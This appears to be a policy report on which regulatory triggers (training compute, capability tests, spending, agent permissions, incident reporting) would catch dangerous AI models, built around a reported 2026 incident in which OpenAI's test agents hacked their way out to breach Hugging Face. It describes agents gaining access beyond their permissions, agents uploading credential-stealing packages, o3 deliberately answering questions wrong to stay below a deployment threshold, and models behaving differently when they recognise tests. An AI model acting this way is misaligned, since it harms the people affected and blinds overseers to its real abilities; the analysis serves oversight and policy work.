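The Commission's guidelines fill this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a report when a model directly or indirectly leads to such a breach. Neither document is binding, but Bastians and Herbosch find the Commission's reading persuasive because regulators can't supervise risks they don't know about. They think this reading covers both attacks on a model and attacks by one.

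Another difficulty was that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the internal model. But the Act did cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. Bastians and Herbosch argue that once Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, OpenAI had to include relevant information about every model that played a significant part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI's reporting duty would have been much less certain.

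In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a public registry of software packages with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report it. So the European rule worked in July partly because a public model happened to be involved and the developer was willing to report.

### What each trigger would have caught

| Trigger | Before the attack | After the attack |
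|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (state laws) | Cannot be known for either model, because their training compute is unpublished | Still cannot be known; California officials said the incident was not reportable |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Probably met by GPT-5.6 Sol, though its compute is unpublished; the Act's reach over the unreleased model is uncertain | OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office |
| Capability threshold | Partly: OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol required safeguards before release, not during testing | Yes: OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as Sol |
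| Developer spending above $1 billion a year | Yes, but no such law was in force | Yes, if the law required incident reports |
| System or agent trigger | Yes for the number of agents; no for the level of permission | Yes for acting across organisations |
| Harm from an incident | No | No in California, according to officials; yes on the Commission's reading of EU law |

The attack happened during ExploitGym, one of the tests that OpenAI uses to decide how dangerous a model is. A capability threshold triggers safeguards too late if the developer waits for the test result before securing the test. OpenAI could have avoided this by assuming that a new model was at least as dangerous as the last one and containing it accordingly.

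A permission trigger would have worked badly here, although it looks like the most practical of the agent triggers, because these agents had almost no formal permissions. They were not given internet access or a way to contact one another. As on the Zero Energy range, the access that mattered was what they could gain by hacking. A trigger based on the number of agents would have applied, since OpenAI was running tens of thousands, but it would also apply to any large, harmless batch of tests.

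Whether a trigger would have caught the incident also depends on the duty it imposes. SB 53 requires transparency reports only at release, so they don't cover a model that stays inside the company. The law's summaries of risk from internal use could cover such a model, but LawAI notes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

Monitoring would have been more useful. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it tested this after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they did not. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

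A reporting rule could also have helped if it had covered near misses. LawAI recommends that developers report any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. If SB 53's fifteen-day reporting deadline had run from around 26 May, when a team noticed unauthorised internet access, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if officials had done nothing with the report, OpenAI would have had to work out what had happened to write it, and the people in charge of security in July would probably have known about the message board.

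### What followed in California and Washington

The incident quickly changed the politics of SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules on 18 September. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, including an emergency "kill switch".

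State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. His claim is hard to check because SB 1047 relied partly on training compute. The bill's supporters also point to the yearly outside audits it would have required.

LawAI would keep a compute threshold for deciding which developers the law covers, but drop it for incident reports. A covered developer would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. LawAI expects better algorithms to produce models that surpass today's frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Under its proposal, the internal model's exact compute would not have mattered, as long as OpenAI had another model above the threshold.

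California published its own recommendations on 18 November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Besides the independent testing already mentioned, the Governor's summary lists baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies. Developers would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, an idea that SB 27 turned into limits on research compute a few weeks later.

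None of the recommendations in the governor's summary mentions an amount of training compute. Testing during training would cover a model like OpenAI's internal one, which a rule about releases would miss. But standards for "all" AI companies would also cover the small developers that compute thresholds were meant to exempt, unless legislators add a criterion based on size or danger.

The recommendations have no legal force yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent audits of AI developers, urged Newsom to act now by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

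Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, called for a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning (RL), which he described as "the exact issue" behind the incident. A trigger based on RL would have covered the internal model regardless of its training compute, but it would hardly narrow down whom to regulate.

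## Which triggers can be measured and enforced

Months after the Hugging Face incident, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether either model involved took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A trigger is of little use if a regulator can't check whether a developer has met it. It also has to apply early enough to matter. It should be hard for developers to stay just outside it, and it shouldn't go out of date faster than legislators can change it.

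### Checking a FLOP count

A developer might understate the size of a training run or not declare it at all. Erben and colleagues examined both problems for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

One proposal would require developers to estimate the total compute of each declared run in two ways, from the model's size and data and from the chips and their running time. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so only a gap of more than tenfold would count as implausible. Electricity use could provide a third estimate. The developer supplies all of these figures, so comparing them can catch mistakes but not a consistent set of false numbers.

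A cloud provider that rents out the chips is a more independent source, because its billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long. Suppose the company with the hypothetical coding model rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations per second. The most they could have done is:

10^4 × (5.2 × 10^6) × 10^15 = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum, the total was 2.1 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. At 15 percent, it was 7.8 × 10^24, which is below it. The bill alone can't show whether the total exceeded the threshold, though data on traffic between the chips would narrow the range. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or from developers willing to share their records. If a developer owns its data centres, the Commission has no separate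 supplier to ask.

To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map big computing clusters using public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. The search is easier because few companies have clusters large enough for such a run. Employees who report a hidden run would need legal protection. Using the chips themselves to record the work would be more reliable, but the technology isn't ready.

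Regulators could also investigate any model whose test scores are unusually high for its declared compute. RL makes this check much less reliable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics with roughly 3 percent more compute, so an inspector using its score would probably suspect a large hidden training run that never happened.

RL also makes training harder to recognise. Pretraining is distinctive because it usually needs thousands of chips on a very fast network. During RL, many of the chips are generating attempts at tasks, which looks much like serving customers. Suppose a cloud provider sees 5,000 chips generating computer code. The work counts as training compute if the developer trains on the code, but not if the code was only produced for customers. Only the developer's records show how the code was used.

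Compute is still the earliest measure available for any particular model. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main pretraining run. A developer that keeps adding RL to an existing model has no such moment, so they suggest that it notify the regulator when it commits to a training plan that will take the model over the threshold within a set period.

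### Tests that a model may recognise

An outsider with access to a model can test its abilities directly, as the AI Security Institute did with the Astra models. But the result depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting the model to perform as well as it can. A developer could therefore stay below a capability threshold by testing less thoroughly, without falsifying anything. A law that used such a threshold would have to set a minimum effort, including the budget, the tools and whether evaluators may first train the model on similar tasks.

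Even a thorough evaluation can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models both test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The same year, Anthropic reported that in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some settings.

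OpenAI and Apollo Research found similar effects in a study of covert behaviour, such as hiding relevant information from users. Special training reduced its rate in o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model was less likely to act covertly when its reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, so the figures may overstate how well the training worked.

In one example, o3 read a document that said a model wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 percent on chemistry questions, and decided to get some of the answers wrong. This shows that a model can work out what a capability threshold is for and try to stay below it, but it doesn't show how often models hide their abilities, because the document was part of the experiment.

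The agents in the July 2026 incident also planned around how they thought ExploitGym would score them, but they were trying to pass. Most of the evidence that models behave differently under test concerns honesty and rule-following, not technical ability. The distinction matters because a model can fake good behaviour, but it can't take over a network without the ability to do so.

A model's ability to recognize tests casts far more doubt on its failures in capability tests than on its successes. Evaluators can partly compensate by training the model to do the task and checking whether its score jumps, or by using tests that closely resemble real work.

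Outsiders who didn't run a test have to trust the report of it. According to Ansari, some AI providers offer tools for running and reporting evaluations, but none signs the results in a way that would let others verify them. The model that passed the test might also differ from the one the company later deploys.

### Counting what happens in use

Triggers based on inference require records of models already running. Ansari used documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services to sort 20 measures for governing inference by how soon they could work.

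| When it could work | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 15 | Token counts, customer identity, output filters, limits on use, tool permissions, ways to suspend a customer |
| In 2 to 3 years | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside protected hardware; logs of which parts of a model handled a request |
| In 5 to 10 years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
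| Speculative | 1 | Energy use per request |

A rating of "Now" means that at least one large provider already uses the basic technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. The ratings involve some judgement. A second person rated seven of the measures, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

Providers already count reasoning tokens for billing, so they could easily report when a customer exceeds a set amount. They could also enforce a limit. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic limited customers to 30,000 input tokens a minute on its lowest paid tier and up to 10 million on its highest. But outsiders would have to trust the provider's figures, because most of the measures that would prove which model ran, and on what, aren't ready.

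How well the measures work also depends on whom they are meant to stop. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with few resources, but only six against a better-resourced user and three against a state-level one. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, since nearly all depend on an honest operator. The same weakness applies to open-weight models run on private hardware, where there may be no provider to keep records.

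A token limit would also become outdated quickly. As models get more efficient, they need less computation for the same task, so Ansari warns that a measure calibrated to today's systems could miss equally capable ones later.

### Identifying agents

An investigator applying a trigger based on groups of agents would need to know who runs each agent, which model it uses, what it is allowed to do, what it did and which other agent asked it to. Some of this information exists. Large providers can link requests to a customer's account, and all four providers in Ansari's study let customers restrict the tools an agent can use. A trigger based on permissions could use those settings.

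Anthropic and Google also attach digital signatures to some of a model's reasoning or tool calls. When that material comes back in a later request, the provider can use the signature to check that nobody has altered it. A third party can't use the signature to confirm which agent took an action, so it wouldn't help much in a dispute between two companies.

The largest gap is in tracking delegation. If the coding company's agent asks a cloud provider's agent to rent more chips, and that agent passes the request to a third company, a reliable record would show that all three acted on one person's instructions. Ansari considered such a measure but left it out because no provider in the study offered it and it had at most one academic source. None of the 20 measures counts agents either. A customer's bill shows how many tokens the customer used, but not how many agents used them.

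Companies also have to keep logs long enough for investigators to use them. OpenAI deletes its abuse-monitoring logs for outside customers after 30 days by default, while Google's standard period is 90 days. In the July incident, 68 days passed between the first note on the shared service and the start of OpenAI's investigation. If a customer's agents had followed the same timetable, OpenAI's 30-day default would have deleted the earliest logs before the investigation began. Keeping logs longer would help investigators, but companies would also hold more of their customers' private data.

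### Auditing how a company divides its compute

A developer's total spending is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts. Erben and colleagues point out that the cost of training one model is hard to define, since people disagree about whether to include staff or experiments. A threshold based on all research spending avoids much of that problem, though someone must still decide which projects count as frontier AI.

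A spending threshold can go out of date as quickly as a FLOP threshold, or more quickly. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year on the hardest benchmarks, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. Together, these figures imply that the cost of reaching a given ability falls about fourfold a year. A spending threshold therefore goes out of date slowly only if it is meant to cover the biggest companies rather than everyone who can build a dangerous model.

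Limits on what a company does with its chips, such as the research cap in SB 27, need much more detailed records. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed that companies log each computing job with the chip-hours it used, who or what started it, the model and data involved, and whether its output would be used in training. Staff and AI systems would then separate capabilities research, which makes models more capable, from all other work, and estimate how much of the company's compute was idle. Work that helped both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities research.

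The company might publish the resulting breakdown every two weeks, along with its methods, its likely errors and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that aren't capabilities research. A third-party auditor would verify the breakdown. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first include these disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks, then move them to financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements.

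The audit's designers don't think the basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to understate how much compute they use for research. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, but they haven't based this figure on an audit of a real company. If it means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 20 percent for research might really be using 26 percent. If that company had 50,000 chips and a research cap of 10,000, it would be 3,000 chips over the cap. An audit this accurate would easily detect a company using half its chips for research, but not one slightly over the cap.

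### Changing the rules in time

The EU can change its compute threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act directs the Commission to update it through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers from legislators. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend the period by another three. Erben and colleagues suggest twice-yearly reviews of how many models the threshold covers, how capable recent models are and how much algorithms have improved. Alternatively, the threshold could stay at a tenth of the largest known training run.

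The recommendation to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP was based on the view that 10^25 would cover too many models. It looks worse now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Under the higher threshold, the Commission could still designate such models individually, but they would no longer qualify automatically.

California's procedure is slower. The California Department of Technology collected public comments until 1 June 2026 for the first yearly review of SB 53's definitions, which is due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can make them. The department must also follow a federal definition where it is consistent with SB 53's purposes, so a new threshold set by Congress could influence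 California's.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both provisions to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly analysis.

The delay could matter a great deal. Suppose the legislature acts on the first review and a new threshold takes effect in January 2028, more than two years after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will be about twelve times lower by then. A model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would need about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than even the European threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after SB 53 passed that DeepSeek's latest models were below the law's threshold, although federal tests had found them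 far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Imposing detailed rules too early might leave the state stuck with bad ones, but waiting could expose people to serious harm.

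The report argues that California's early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape its approach for years. It also says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own development. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject. One writer now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

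Verification is the weaker part of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach because the legislature dropped the audits. California has begun to fill this gap with two newer laws. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws could provide auditors, but the auditors would still need access to the models and records.

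### Which triggers work well together

| Trigger | Can an outsider check it? | When does it apply? | How easy is it to stay just outside? | How quickly does it age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, using cloud records | Before pretraining | Fairly easy with efficient RL | Quickly |
| Capability | Yes, with access to the model, but a failure proves little | Once there is a model to test | Easy if the developer chooses how hard to test | The definition slowly, the tests quickly |
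| Inference compute | Mostly from the provider's own records | During use | Fairly easy if the limit is per call | Quickly |
| Developer spending | Mostly, using audited accounts | Before any particular model exists | Hard for the largest developers | Slowly, if the aim is to cover those developers |
| Agent permissions | Yes, with access to the operator's settings | Before the agent starts work | Easy if agents can gain access by hacking | Slowly |

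Spending and capability triggers work well together. Under a spending trigger, the largest developers know in advance that they must allow testing, and they can't avoid it by training a smaller model or adding RL. Capability tests then determine which models need safeguards. An outside evaluator should set the minimum effort for those tests, because a developer could otherwise avoid the safeguards by testing badly.

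This combination misses small companies, so regulators could keep a fairly low compute threshold for them. A small company that crossed it would only have to notify the regulator and run some quick tests, with heavier duties if the results were worrying. If regulators could also designate individual models, as the European Commission can, they could cover dangerous models below the threshold, provided that someone noticed them.

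Compute audits could also improve the FLOP count. Larsen and Dean want each log to record whether a model's output will feed into training, which a cloud provider can't see during RL. An auditor could use the same logs to check both a model's total training compute and the share of chips the company uses for research.

Because models can recognise tests and evaluators can miss abilities, regulators also need evidence from actual use. Reports of incidents and near misses could prompt new tests of a model that had seemed safe. Permission settings and logs kept for longer would help investigators work out what agents did, especially if companies agreed on how to record delegation.

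These combinations depend on a regulator being able to inspect a developer, cloud provider or operator. They would do little about a hostile government running its own model, or a criminal group running a modified open-weight model on its own chips.
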